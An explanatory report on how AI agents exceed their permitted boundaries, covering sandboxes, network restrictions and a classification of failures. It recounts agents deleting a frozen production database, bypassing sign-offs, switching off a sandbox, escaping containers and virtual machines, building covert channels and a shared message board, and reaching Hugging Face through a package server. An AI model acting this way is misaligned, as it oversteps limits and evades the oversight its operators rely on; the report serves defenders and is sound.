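# Boundary failures in AI agent deployments: a classification into technical, procedural, organisational and evidentiary failures

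## What a boundary is and four ways it can fail

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that takes many steps towards a goal with little human involvement. Its boundary is the set of arrangements meant to keep it within what its operators have permitted. Some of these arrangements are technical, such as a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) or a password that opens only certain folders. Others include a manager's approval before a payment goes out, a written instruction, a named employee who answers for the agent, or a log that somebody reads afterwards. A boundary failure is a breakdown in these arrangements that lets the agent go beyond what is permitted or leaves nobody able to show whether it did.

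The most dramatic boundary failures have happened during security tests. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the 2026 incidents in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached real organisations' systems outside the scope of a test. Everyday failures are smaller. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 incidents from public repositories. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen with his card for about $31.

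Definitions of an agent differ on borderline cases. Wang and colleagues treat autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on how much a system does between points of human involvement. By that measure, the same model can be closely supervised in one deployment and almost unsupervised in another. A deployment is any use of an agent where it can affect real systems, including in a developer's own tests.

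### An agent at work on customer files

Suppose a wholesaler keeps entries for 8,000 customers in a database, and letters and invoices in a shared folder. The sales manager asks an agent to merge duplicate entries, put telephone numbers into one format and move each letter to the right customer's folder. The agent's model can only produce text, and the software around it treats some of that text as tool calls. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) defines a tool call as a structured request to execute a named function with specific parameters. For example, a call might name the function "update record" and supply a customer number and a corrected telephone number. The software runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call. A job of this size can take thousands of calls, and the manager may see none of them.

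Before the database accepts a call, the agent has to present a credential, meaning a password, key or token tied to an identity the database recognises. The database then allows only what that identity has rights to do, regardless of what the manager requested.

For each call, the database and the agent's own software log the time, the identity, the function and the entry changed. These logs and the session transcript form the record, from which someone can later reconstruct what the agent did.

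### Mandate, reach and excess reach

The agent's mandate is what its operators have authorised it to do, for whom and on which systems. Its reach is what it can in fact do with the access, tools and credentials available to it. Write *P* for the set of permitted actions and *R* for the set of reachable ones. The excess reach is then

*E* = *R* − *P*,

the actions that the agent can take and has no authority to take.

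Suppose the wholesaler's IT staff, to save time, gave the agent the sales manager's login. *R* now includes opening the salary folder, exporting the whole customer table and writing to every customer at once. None of these actions is in *P*. If the agent works for a year without doing any of them, there has been excess reach all year but no out-of-scope action. Excess reach of this kind tends to last. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) points out that mistakes which open an unwanted path go unnoticed in normal use, because normal use rarely includes trying that path.

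An out-of-scope action need not involve any escape. An agent that merges duplicate customer entries needs the delete function to remove the spare ones, and that function also works on a customer who has not ordered since 2019. If the agent deletes such customers as clutter, it has used the right tool, through the login its operators supplied, on the database they pointed it to. When *P* and *R* are listed by tool, they match and the excess reach is nil, even though listing them by action and entry gives an excess of thousands of deletions. The sets are therefore meaningful only if each action is listed with its object and circumstances.

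The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes a similar case from August 2026, in which a gym-booking assistant in Australia removed another customer from a waiting list while booking classes for its user. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body (CoSAI, 2026), observes that the agent never escaped anything. Its permissions specified which function it could call but not whose booking it could act on.

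An agent may also attempt an action outside both *R* and *P*, such as opening a forbidden folder that its login does not unlock. The attempt does no damage, but it still counts as an out-of-scope action and can be a useful warning. The opposite mismatch, *P* − *R*, contains the actions that the agent is permitted to take but cannot. It creates work for the operator and has its own risks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a practitioner's account of a year of internal deployments in which overly narrow permissions left agents reasoning from an incomplete view, while broad ones let small mistakes have large consequences. This is only one anecdote, but it explains why operators do not simply reduce *R* to the minimum.

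Both sets can change over time. *P* grows when the manager adds a task. *R* grows when the agent finds a password in a letter it is filing, and it can be larger than anyone realises from the first day. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how an agent that logs in to a server offering many tools may gain access to all of them at once, and so accumulate far more permissions than anyone meant to grant.

### Four classes of failure

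An investigator looking at a deployment can ask four questions, and a bad answer to each marks a different class of boundary failure.

| Class | Question | In the customer-file deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Could the agent reach what it should not? | The login also opens the salary folder. |
| Procedural | Did a required check decide anything? | The manager must approve each batch of merges, but her screen shows only the number of changes, and she approves every batch. |
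| Organisational | Had anyone settled what was permitted and who must act? | Nobody decided whether long-inactive customers count as clutter, or who should answer if the agent asks. |
| Evidentiary | Can anyone tell what happened? | The log shows the manager's name against every deletion, both hers and the agent's. |

Wang and colleagues recount a technical failure in which Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live production database, although the company's founder had placed it under an explicit freeze on code and actions. As an instruction, the freeze narrowed *P* and left *R* as it was. It therefore enlarged the excess reach, because every change the agent could still make became an out-of-scope action the moment the freeze began. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the general point that telling an agent to avoid one option of a tool leaves the destructive call reachable.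 Good instructions and good training make a forbidden action less likely, but Uchibeke objects to relying on training because it shifts an agent's behaviour overall without guaranteeing any single output.

Under the test in the table, excess access is a technical failure even if nobody has used it. Few deployments would meet this standard, so failing it means little until someone measures the excess. One measure is the blast radius, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before the system requires a new authorisation decision. A login that opens one unneeded folder of old invoices and a login that can erase the company's backups both fail the test, but only the second is a serious concern.

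An incident involving Amazon's agent Kiro illustrates a procedural failure. Amazon requires two people to sign off changes to its live systems, but Kiro, which was assigned to fix a bug, bypassed the sign-off using elevated access inherited from an engineer. According to Wang and colleagues, an Amazon cloud service in mainland China went offline for roughly thirteen hours. A sign-off can also fail when the agent does wait for approval, if the person approving has no means of judging the request.

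Organisational failures are harder to see, because every mechanism may be working as its designers intended. AISI's *Incident Report* concerns a cyber evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents internet access on purpose and, as Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports, nobody had told them explicitly what they were prohibited from doing there. In that respect, the failure was the lack of a decision about what the access was for, not a breach of a technical barrier. An organisation also has to decide who must act, and Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), written for the government of New South Wales, asks for a named owner for each agent and clear paths for escalating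 a problem.

An incident that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 is an example of an evidentiary failure. According to Raftari, it dated from January, but the company's first review of its test sessions left some out and so missed it. This is a mild instance because the transcripts existed and Anthropic could go back to them. A shared login can leave a gap in the record that no later review will fill. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity to which a system grants authorisations a principal, and treat it as the unit of accountability. If an employee and an agent act under one principal, a reviewer cannot tell from the database log which of them acted. Digital NSW accordingly recommends that each agent ideally have its own identity.

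An incident can belong to several classes. Kiro's inherited access was a technical failure that also made a procedural one possible, and if nobody at Amazon had decided whether an agent may inherit an engineer's rights, an organisational failure lay behind both. It makes sense to record every class that applies because each needs a different repair. Narrowing a login will not fix a poor approval screen, for example, and fixing the screen will not settle whether old customers count as clutter. Wang and colleagues do the same with their twelve failure modes, assigning each incident every mode that its sources support.

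The four classes are a way of organising failures, not an established standard. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), for instance, sorts risks into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structural, and accountability risks. The four classes have no counterpart to "behaviour", which is a real omission, because they cover the arrangements around an agent and not why it acted. CoSAI gives a reason to start with those arrangements. It recommends treating an agent as a possible insider threat, which describes the agent's access and capability and implies nothing about its intent. An agent has the same login whether it misreads its task or follows a hostile instruction hidden in a customer's letter, though the difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to train better agents.

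### Three ideas from computer security

People ran programs they did not fully trust long before AI agents existed, and much of the vocabulary still comes from three ideas from the 1970s.

The confinement problem is the oldest. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Wrong results are evidence that the program has done its job badly, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson sorted the ways data could get out into three kinds of channel. Storage channels include a file that the program leaves where its owner can collect it. Legitimate channels exist for another purpose, such as the bill for the service, whose figures could carry a little information. Covert channels are those that nobody designed to carry information, such as the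 program's effect on the speed of the machine.

Total isolation would solve the problem, since a program that calls no other program cannot leak through one, but Lampson rejected the rule as impractical because even innocuous requests to the operating system count as calls. His weaker rule, which he named transitivity, lets a confined program call another if the customer trusts the second program or if that program is also confined. The wholesaler's agent, for example, might need to send postal addresses to an outside service that checks them. If that service can also store text or fetch web pages on request, the agent can reach whatever the service can, so a boundary that encloses only the agent is in the wrong place.

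As Lampson observed, confinement is a constraint on a program while it runs, not an intrinsic property of the program, so it makes little sense to call a model "contained" without naming the deployment. His doubt that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity has also held up. His problem covers only a program that leaks the customer's data, whereas an agent can also take actions such as deleting that data or spending the customer's money. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues on theoretical grounds that a tight limit on how much information leaks need not limit the harm when agents can coordinate with one another.

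Least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder, who wanted every program and every user to operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In the notation above, the operator should shrink *R* − *P* without removing anything from *P*. They argued that fewer privileges limit the damage from an accident or error and leave fewer programs to audit when someone asks who misused a privilege. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) restates the principle for agents, adding that the minimum should follow the current task as it evolves and that any wider access should need explicit authorisation. The agent would have the delete function while it merges duplicates and lose it when it starts on the letters.

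Limiting an agent's permissions to what its job requires is hard in practice. A payroll program needs the same files every month, so its owner can list them in advance. But people often give a job to an agent because nobody has worked out the steps. Whoever sets the agent's permissions must then guess what it will need, and granting too much access is more convenient than granting too little.

Complete mediation, also from Saltzer and Schroeder, requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorised. They drew out three consequences that systems still get wrong. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Designers should distrust any shortcut that reuses an earlier answer, because the authority may have changed since. The checks must also cover start-up, recovery and maintenance. CoSAI applies the principle to agents by sending every tool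 call, file access, network request and new process through a checking point that the agent cannot alter. It also warns that a checking point that tests only whether the agent may call a given function would still have let the gym cancellation through, so the check must also cover the object of the call.

Some evidence supports putting the check outside the model. Uchibeke built a system that compares each tool call with a fixed policy before the call runs, and offered a bounty to people who could talk the agent into forbidden actions. Under a permissive policy, they manipulated the model successfully 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, none of a comparable group's 879 attempts succeeded. Uchibeke works for APort Technologies and tested their own design, so the figures still need independent replication. Uchibeke also acknowledges that such a check does not stop actions within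 the authorised scope that turn out to have unintended side effects.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates two questions: whether a policy expresses what the user intended to delegate, and whether execution respects the policy. The older principles of least privilege and complete mediation address the second. They depend on somebody having already worked out *P*. If the wholesaler never decided what to do about inactive customers, even perfect enforcement of its policy will leave that gap in place.

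### How far the evidence goes

Much of what we know about boundary failures comes from tests in which the testers had switched safeguards off. AISI explains that it deliberately tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled to find out what a model is capable of. This is a sensible way to look for the upper limit, but it makes the results a poor guide to how often the same model would misbehave in a product with its safeguards on.

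Much of the rest comes from the developers' own reports. Developers know their systems better than any outsider does, but they also choose what to publish. Raftari notes that participants in the 2026 incidents wrote much of the public record, and therefore does not claim that the comparison is forensically independent. Google's case had no public technical report, only statements to journalists.

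Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 test sessions, or about two in every 100,000. This figure doesn't measure how often agents fail at work, because the models in those incidents were running without their normal cyber safeguards in a third party's misconfigured test environment, and because the review missed a fourth incident.

Incident collections, by contrast, record failures in deployed systems, but only those that somebody noticed and published. Of the 695 cases that Wang and colleagues gathered, 261 involve what they call a boundary violation, in which the agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. Their term covers more than breaches of an operator's mandate. It includes an image tool that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. Wang and colleagues decline to infer from their counts how common any failure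 is. They checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 repository records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. If the sample is representative, the search missed about 230 incidents that were already on public record.

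## Sandboxes that separate an agent's code from its host

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that, without a sandbox, a coding agent runs commands with the same permissions as the user who started it. On a sales manager's computer, those permissions would cover her email, her saved passwords and every shared drive she has open. A sandbox gives the agent's code its own environment, with fewer files and tighter limits than the host, which is the machine the sandbox runs on. OpenAI, for example, runs some training and evaluation tasks on isolated virtual computers in the cloud. These computers carry out the actions a model requests, such as editing a presentation, and restrict whether those actions can affect anything outside.

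### What happens when an agent runs a command

Suppose the wholesaler's agent writes a short program to find customers who share a telephone number. The model, which usually runs on its developer's servers, puts the command to run it in a tool call, and the agent's software starts the program inside the sandbox. The program can compare numbers by itself, but to open the customer file it has to send a request, called a system call, to the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, disks and network connections. It checks whether the program is allowed to open the file, then opens it or returns an error. When the program finishes, the agent's software passes the list of duplicates back to the model.

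The sandbox encloses the code that the agent runs, while the model runs elsewhere. In some set-ups the agent's own software is also inside the sandbox, which then needs at least one connection to the model's servers. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers that keeps this connection open even when the user has cut off all others.

Prasakis distinguishes two boundaries. The boundary between the sandbox and the host protects the host's files and programs. The boundary between the sandbox and every other machine keeps data from leaking out and prevents the agent from attacking outsiders. Either boundary can fail while the other holds.

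How well a sandbox protects its host depends largely on which kernel answers the code's system calls. With ordinary process restrictions, the code runs as a normal program on the host, and the host's kernel denies it certain files or types of request. A container also gives the code its own view of the file system, the network and other running programs. The host's kernel still answers the system calls, however, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug in one container is present in all of them. gVisor intercepts the calls with a substitute kernel that sits between the code and the host's kernel.

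A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, supplies the machine's simulated disk, network card and screen. MicroVMs such as Firecracker are virtual machines with most of these simulated devices removed.

| Arrangement | Kernel that answers system calls | What the code still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | The host's | Everything the user can open |
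| Process restrictions | The host's | The kernel, plus any files and connections the rules leave open |
| Container | The host's | The kernel, the container software and anything passed in |
| Container with a substitute kernel | The substitute | The host's kernel, behind the substitute |
| Virtual machine | Its own | The monitor, the simulated devices, the physical hardware and anything passed in |

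A virtual machine still relies on software running on the host. When code inside saves a file, the machine's own kernel writes to a simulated disk, and the monitor turns that into a real write on the host. Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, adds that users want to see the machine's screen, move files in and out, and usually give it some network access. For each of these, software on the host must handle data that the agent controls.

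### How sandboxes fail

People often run coding agents without switching on a sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 68 users and found that 26 currently ran their agents in a sandbox and 35 never had. Prasakis recruited respondents through personal contacts, a start-up community and university forums, and treats the results as anecdotal. A third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use among ordinary developers could well be lower.

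An operator can also believe that a sandbox is running when it is not. On the software development platform GitLab, if an agent's job cannot create its sandbox, the job by default runs without one, and the only sign is a warning in the log. GitLab has since added a setting that makes such jobs fail instead, though the setting cannot guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own software image. CoSAI recommends testing before every run that the sandbox blocks what it should.

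A flaw in a shared component is harder to prevent, because it can exist even when the operator has set everything up correctly. If the host's kernel or the virtual machine monitor has a bug, code inside the sandbox may be able to exploit it and act outside the sandbox. Operators depend on others to fix these bugs, and fixes can arrive late. Dinaburg found that his Linux distribution had not yet passed on some fixes its suppliers had already made, partly because nobody had labelled the bugs as security problems.

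Other openings are deliberate. An agent that tidies customer files needs access to them, so somebody has to connect a folder on the host to the sandbox. SideKernel does this automatically with the user's current folder, and Prasakis accepts that the agent may then read, edit or destroy anything in it. The wholesaler's sandbox could work as designed while the agent deleted every letter in the shared folder. A control connection to the software that manages the containers is more dangerous, because it can give the agent control of the host itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* lists exposed connections of this kind among the misconfigurations that arise easily in developers' tools and fast-moving prototypes. Isolation also doesn't block network access that the operator has granted. In the institute's own incident, for instance, the agents did not escape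 a sandbox.

Some sandboxes fail because the agent can change their settings. CoSAI describes a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was blocked by its sandbox and switched it off to continue its task. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a proposed scale for the strength of such limits. From weakest to strongest, its levels include no enforcement, limits that a program can ignore, limits that the program cannot bypass but an operator could reconfigure, and limits that the kernel enforces and nobody can reverse once they apply. GitLab protects the sandbox's settings folder, and it reads a project's network rules only from the main version of the code, so an agent cannot loosen those rules by editing its working copy.

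Finally, changes made in one run can affect the next. Users told Prasakis that they wanted to save a working set-up, so SideKernel lets them carry installed packages and changed settings into later sandboxes. If an agent installs a malicious package by mistake, the next agent may start with that package installed. Deleting the sandbox after each job avoids this problem but also discards useful changes. As a middle way, *Sandlock* (2026) describes a tool that restricts ordinary processes and captures their changes to files, so that the operator can preview the changes and then keep or discard them.

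### The NanoGPT pull request

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) disclosed a sandbox failure during an internal evaluation. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model under test, which OpenAI had designed to work on its own for very long periods, found a new schedule for reducing the learning rate that improved the result significantly.

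The model was instructed to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Under the benchmark's instructions, entrants had to submit results as a pull request, a public proposal to change the code, on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. The sandbox should have blocked outside access, but after about an hour the model found a vulnerability in it and opened pull request 287 in the public repository.

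OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the same benchmark. The request disclosed a training method, which was harmless enough, but an agent could make a customer table public by the same route.

Earlier models had faced the same conflicting instructions. According to OpenAI, they were less persistent, found no vulnerability and gave up on the pull request. Their failure is weak evidence of the sandbox's strength, because they had hardly tested it.

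A simple model shows why persistence matters. Suppose a sandbox has a flaw, and each attempt to get out has an independent chance *p* of finding it. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of escaping the sandbox, an agent has about a 1% chance of escaping at least once in ten attempts and about a 63% chance in a thousand. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. An agent that learns from its failures will do better than the figures predict, and one that repeats the same hopeless idea will do worse. If the sandbox has no flaw that the agent is able to find, the chance is zero however many times it tries. A sandbox that was adequate for agents that stop after a few refusals may therefore be inadequate for one that keeps trying all night, and a ten-minute test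 will not reveal the difference.

This can happen even when the model isn't hostile. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that Abhishek Bhardwaj, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, warned a conference on 1 July that models might try to take full control of a system in an "overzealous" attempt to help.

An agent that keeps trying also gives the operator more chances to notice, since each failed attempt can trigger a warning. CoSAI recommends alerts for blocked requests and for any attempt to alter the sandbox's settings. OpenAI paused access to the model and redesigned its monitoring before restoring limited use.

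### How often models get out of containers

The NanoGPT case is a single event. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measures the ability to escape more systematically. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, runs a container inside a virtual machine and stores a secret text in a file on that machine, outside the container. The model can run commands in the container and succeeds if it reads the file. If it escapes the container, it is still inside the virtual machine, so it cannot reach the researchers' own systems.

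Four of the 18 scenarios concern the software that coordinates many containers, eight concern the software that runs each container, and six concern the kernel. The researchers put a known type of weakness into every scenario and told the models to escape, but did not tell them which weakness it was. Each model made five attempts at each scenario, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the units in which models read and write text.

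GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped their sandboxes in about half of their attempts, the smaller Claude Haiku in 18%, and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. The large models did well on scenarios that a security professional would need less than half an hour to solve, many of which involved common misconfigurations. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded 40% of the time on scenarios of medium difficulty, and no model solved the two hardest levels. Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

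Those results went out of date within two months. The researchers ran newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens, and Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every scenario. Because it had forty times the token budget of the earlier models, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the model. Mythos Preview failed 14 individual attempts, and in each one its own actions had damaged the sandbox, which stopped responding. Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures because a crash in a real deployment would attract attention and stop the agent.

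The benchmark also offers some evidence that persistence helps only models with the skill to use it. GPT-5.2 stopped early in 92.3% of its failed attempts, whereas Opus 4.5 always continued to the token limit. GPT-5.2 succeeded only 27% of the time, less often than GPT-5. Like Opus, Haiku 4.5 never stopped early, but it escaped far less often.

These percentages do not measure how likely an agent is to escape a well-maintained container in ordinary work, because the models were told to escape, the containers had deliberate weaknesses, and nobody was watching for an attack. However, Marchand and colleagues discovered during development that models had found four unintended ways out. They recommend treating plain isolation with Docker, the most familiar container software, as insufficient by default. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose guidance they cite, recommends at minimum a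 virtual machine, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

### What virtual machines improve, cost and leave open

In a virtual machine, an agent's code can take over the guest kernel and still not control the host. To do that, it must exploit a second flaw, either in the virtual machine monitor or in something else the guest and host share. *Tracekit Box* presents a sandbox that uses the Firecracker microVM because Firecracker simulates few devices and lets the host decide exactly which channels the code inside receives.

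Sandboxing adds relatively little time to long tasks. Firecracker starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds, so starting a new one for each of 3,000 tool calls would add about ten minutes at 200 milliseconds each. *Sandlock* argues that the overhead of containers and microVMs can be out of proportion to a program that runs for only 50 milliseconds. Its own sandbox is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds by restricting ordinary processes, which means relying on the host's kernel. According to *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, gVisor's substitute kernel adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and makes file reads 20 to 40% slower. Users would barely notice these delays, since the model takes between half a second and three seconds to respond.

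Sandboxes can be inconvenient to use. Of the 33 current and former sandbox users in Prasakis's survey, eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked having to set everything up again and seven found file sharing hard or slow. The obvious remedies for these problems reconnect the sandbox to the host. SideKernel, for example, automatically makes network services inside the sandbox available on the user's computer, and Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could use this to expose a harmful service.

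A more capable agent may also get through the virtual machine itself. Dinaburg, who works at the security firm Trail of Bits, asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape the kind of virtual machine he normally uses for sandboxing. He counts three escapes, though in the first the agent's attack froze the host after about an hour and never gained access. After he installed the available updates, the agent got out through flaws that his distribution had not yet fixed. He then rebuilt the virtualisation software from its latest source code with only the features he needed. In a run of roughly 12 hours, the agent abandoned several approaches before escaping by combining three previously unknown flaws with one whose importance for security nobody had recognised.

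The evidence comes from one tester using one machine, and the agent had been instructed to escape. Dinaburg had also switched off some of the host's hardware protections, although the agent's attempt to exploit this was unreliable. His conclusion that a virtual machine alone can no longer be assumed to contain such an agent still seems right, because a single successful escape refutes that assumption. Schneier (2026) agrees in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* and quotes his warning that even running the machine with a display gives an attacker more to target. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker provided some containment but vulnerabilities remained, and recommends minimal virtual machines and rapid patching.

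The TechRadar piece argues instead that the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox, and that the real problem is telling good sandboxes from bad ones. The container results partly support this, since the models escaped most easily through misconfigurations. But Dinaburg's last escape came after he had updated the software and removed what he didn't need. Careful configuration makes escape take more skill and time, but the most capable agents may still manage it.

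OpenAI has since tested stronger designs, and *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which it published on 23 October 2026, reports that red-teaming agents set to attack its own defences escaped hardened virtual machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, agents in separate microVMs also exchanged information without a network connection or shared writable files. They used the timing of hardware that their machines shared, a modern example of Lampson's covert channels. OpenAI had helped the agents by giving them source code and configuration details, and in most of the communication tests it either pointed them to the channel or supplied a protocol. Most of the channels were slow and hard to use. Running each agent on its own physical computer would remove the channels that depend on shared hardware, but would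 give up much of the saving that makes virtual machines attractive.

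## Network restrictions and indirect routes to the internet

Few agents can do useful work in a sandbox with no network connection. The wholesaler's agent has to query a customer database on another machine, and the programs it writes often depend on packages, which are ready-made software that other people publish on the internet. The operator therefore allows some connections and blocks the rest. These restrictions can fail even when every blocked connection stays blocked, because the agent may find an indirect route, which is a path to a forbidden destination through a service it is allowed to use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took such a route out of a test environment and then compromised production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

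### How operators restrict outbound traffic

Suppose a program in the sandbox tries to download a package from a public website. To get the site's numerical address, it sends the site's name to a resolver, a server that looks up names in the Domain Name System (DNS). If the resolver does not already have the answer, it asks other servers on the internet. The program then tries to connect to the address it has received. A firewall checks this outgoing request against a list of rules and either forwards or drops it.

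An operator can write those rules to allow everything except known bad destinations, but then somebody must think of every bad destination in advance. If the rules block by default, the operator must instead specify what to allow, and the firewall drops any request that no rule allows. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, repeats the standard advice to limit outbound connections to what is necessary.

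The exceptions form a list of allowed destinations. A list of numerical addresses is easy to enforce but hard to maintain, because sites change address and thousands of unrelated sites can share one. Name filtering works a step earlier, by having the resolver refuse to look up any name that is not on the list. This alone does not stop a program that already knows the numerical address, so operators usually need the firewall as well. A lookup is also a small message that can leave the network and bring an answer back, so an unfiltered resolver is itself an outbound connection, although few people would think to list it as one.

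Many operators also put an intermediary between the sandbox and the internet. A package mirror keeps copies of published packages and serves them inside the network. If it doesn't have a package, it downloads it, so the mirror needs its own outside connection. A web cache does the same for web pages. Some caches serve only the copies they already hold, while others fetch live pages on request.

OpenAI's research environment used both kinds of intermediary before July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, some workloads (training runs, tests and other jobs on its shared computers) were meant to have no internet access, while others needed packages or limited browsing. The intermediaries let OpenAI apply rules in one place and see which agent had requested what. They were a reasonable compromise, but each had an outside connection that the sandboxes lacked.

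### Looking for any path

One can check such an arrangement by drawing the network as a graph. Each machine or service is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first may open a connection to the second. The wholesaler's network might have five nodes and four arrows.

| From | To | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Customer database | Read and merge entries |
| Sandbox | Package mirror | Install software |
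| Customer database | Backup server | Make nightly copies |
| Package mirror | Internet | Download packages it does not yet hold |

To check whether the agent can reach the internet, the wholesaler's IT staff should start at the sandbox and follow every arrow. The first step leads to the database and the mirror, and the second leads to the backup server and the internet, so a path exists. If they look only for a direct arrow from the sandbox to the internet, they will find none and may wrongly conclude that the agent is offline.

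For a larger network, a computer can do the same with a table of ones and zeros. Let *a<sub>ij</sub>* be 1 if node *i* may open a connection to node *j*, and 0 otherwise. Write *S* for the sandbox, *D* for the database, *M* for the mirror and *I* for the internet. The direct entry *a<sub>SI</sub>* is 0. The number of two-step routes is the sum of *a<sub>Sk</sub>a<sub>kI</sub>* over every possible intermediate node *k*, and only the nodes that the sandbox can contact contribute anything:

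*a<sub>SD</sub>a<sub>DI</sub>* + *a<sub>SM</sub>a<sub>MI</sub>* = (1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1.

Finding longer routes requires products with more factors. If one node in a network of *n* nodes can reach another, it can do so in at most *n* − 1 steps, so the search always ends.

A path in this graph shows only that an escape may be possible. If the wholesaler's mirror can request packages from one public registry and nothing else, the agent can get packages but reach no further. The agent can use the path to escape if the mirror's settings are too permissive, if a flaw lets it send other requests through the mirror, or if it takes the mirror over. It makes sense to run the check twice, first assuming that every service behaves as its operator intended, then assuming that the agent controls every service it can contact. The second check applies Lampson's transitivity rule to the network. Its result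 will look alarming in most offices, but it is the better estimate of reach for an agent that can find new flaws.

The arrows show which side may open a connection, but data can travel in both directions once it is open. Two agents in separate sandboxes with no arrow between them can still exchange messages if both can write to and read from the same mirror. Lampson would have called the mirror a storage channel.

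To remove the path, the IT staff have to cut one of the connections. They could disconnect the mirror from the internet and load approved packages by hand, or install everything the agent needs beforehand and remove its access to the mirror. In both cases, an agent that needs another package partway through the job has to wait for a person to add it. Fixing a flaw in the mirror is less disruptive, but it leaves all four connections in place.

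### From a package service to Hugging Face

OpenAI's package service was Artifactory, a product made by JFrog, which OpenAI ran inside its research network. On 8 May 2026, a training task referred an agent to documents on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. According to OpenAI, the agent attacked Artifactory to get outside help. The attack failed but left a file in the service. On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file for its task but could not get it, so it left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began to find such notes the next day and added their own.

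This message board worked without a software flaw because the shared credential OpenAI had given the agents to fetch packages also let them write files. In the terms used earlier, fetching packages was within the agents' mandate, and leaving messages was excess reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most training and test settings were supposed to keep agents isolated from one another. The sandboxes did separate them, but the agents could still communicate through the service they all used.

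By 26 May, the agents had also found a route to the internet. They used some information from the message board to exploit a server-side request flaw, which let them make a server send requests on their behalf. Artifactory, which had internet access for downloading packages, now carried other traffic too. This was the sandbox–mirror–internet path from the wholesaler's network.

The board also carried knowledge from one training run to another. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the dates from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On 11 June, OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model, which could use the notes earlier models had left. On 26 June, agents in a cyber evaluation exploited a further flaw to become administrators of Artifactory, and soon ran their own commands on it.

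The agents' activity overloaded the service, which failed late on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make. OpenAI brought a rebuilt service online early on 6 July. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that day. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents had regained internet access, and by the afternoon they had a new message board.

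The repairs closed the flaws that OpenAI knew about and may have been sound in that respect, but they left the sandboxes connected to Artifactory and Artifactory connected to the internet. The agents then needed only one more flaw in Artifactory, which is a large piece of software. If OpenAI had rebuilt the package service so that it was supplied with packages from an internal source and had no outside connection, the agents would have had to look for a different route.

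On 9 July, an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound controls refused the connection, but the agent then went through Artifactory. The direct restriction therefore helped little, although it would have passed a test that checked only whether a sandbox could open a connection to an outside website.

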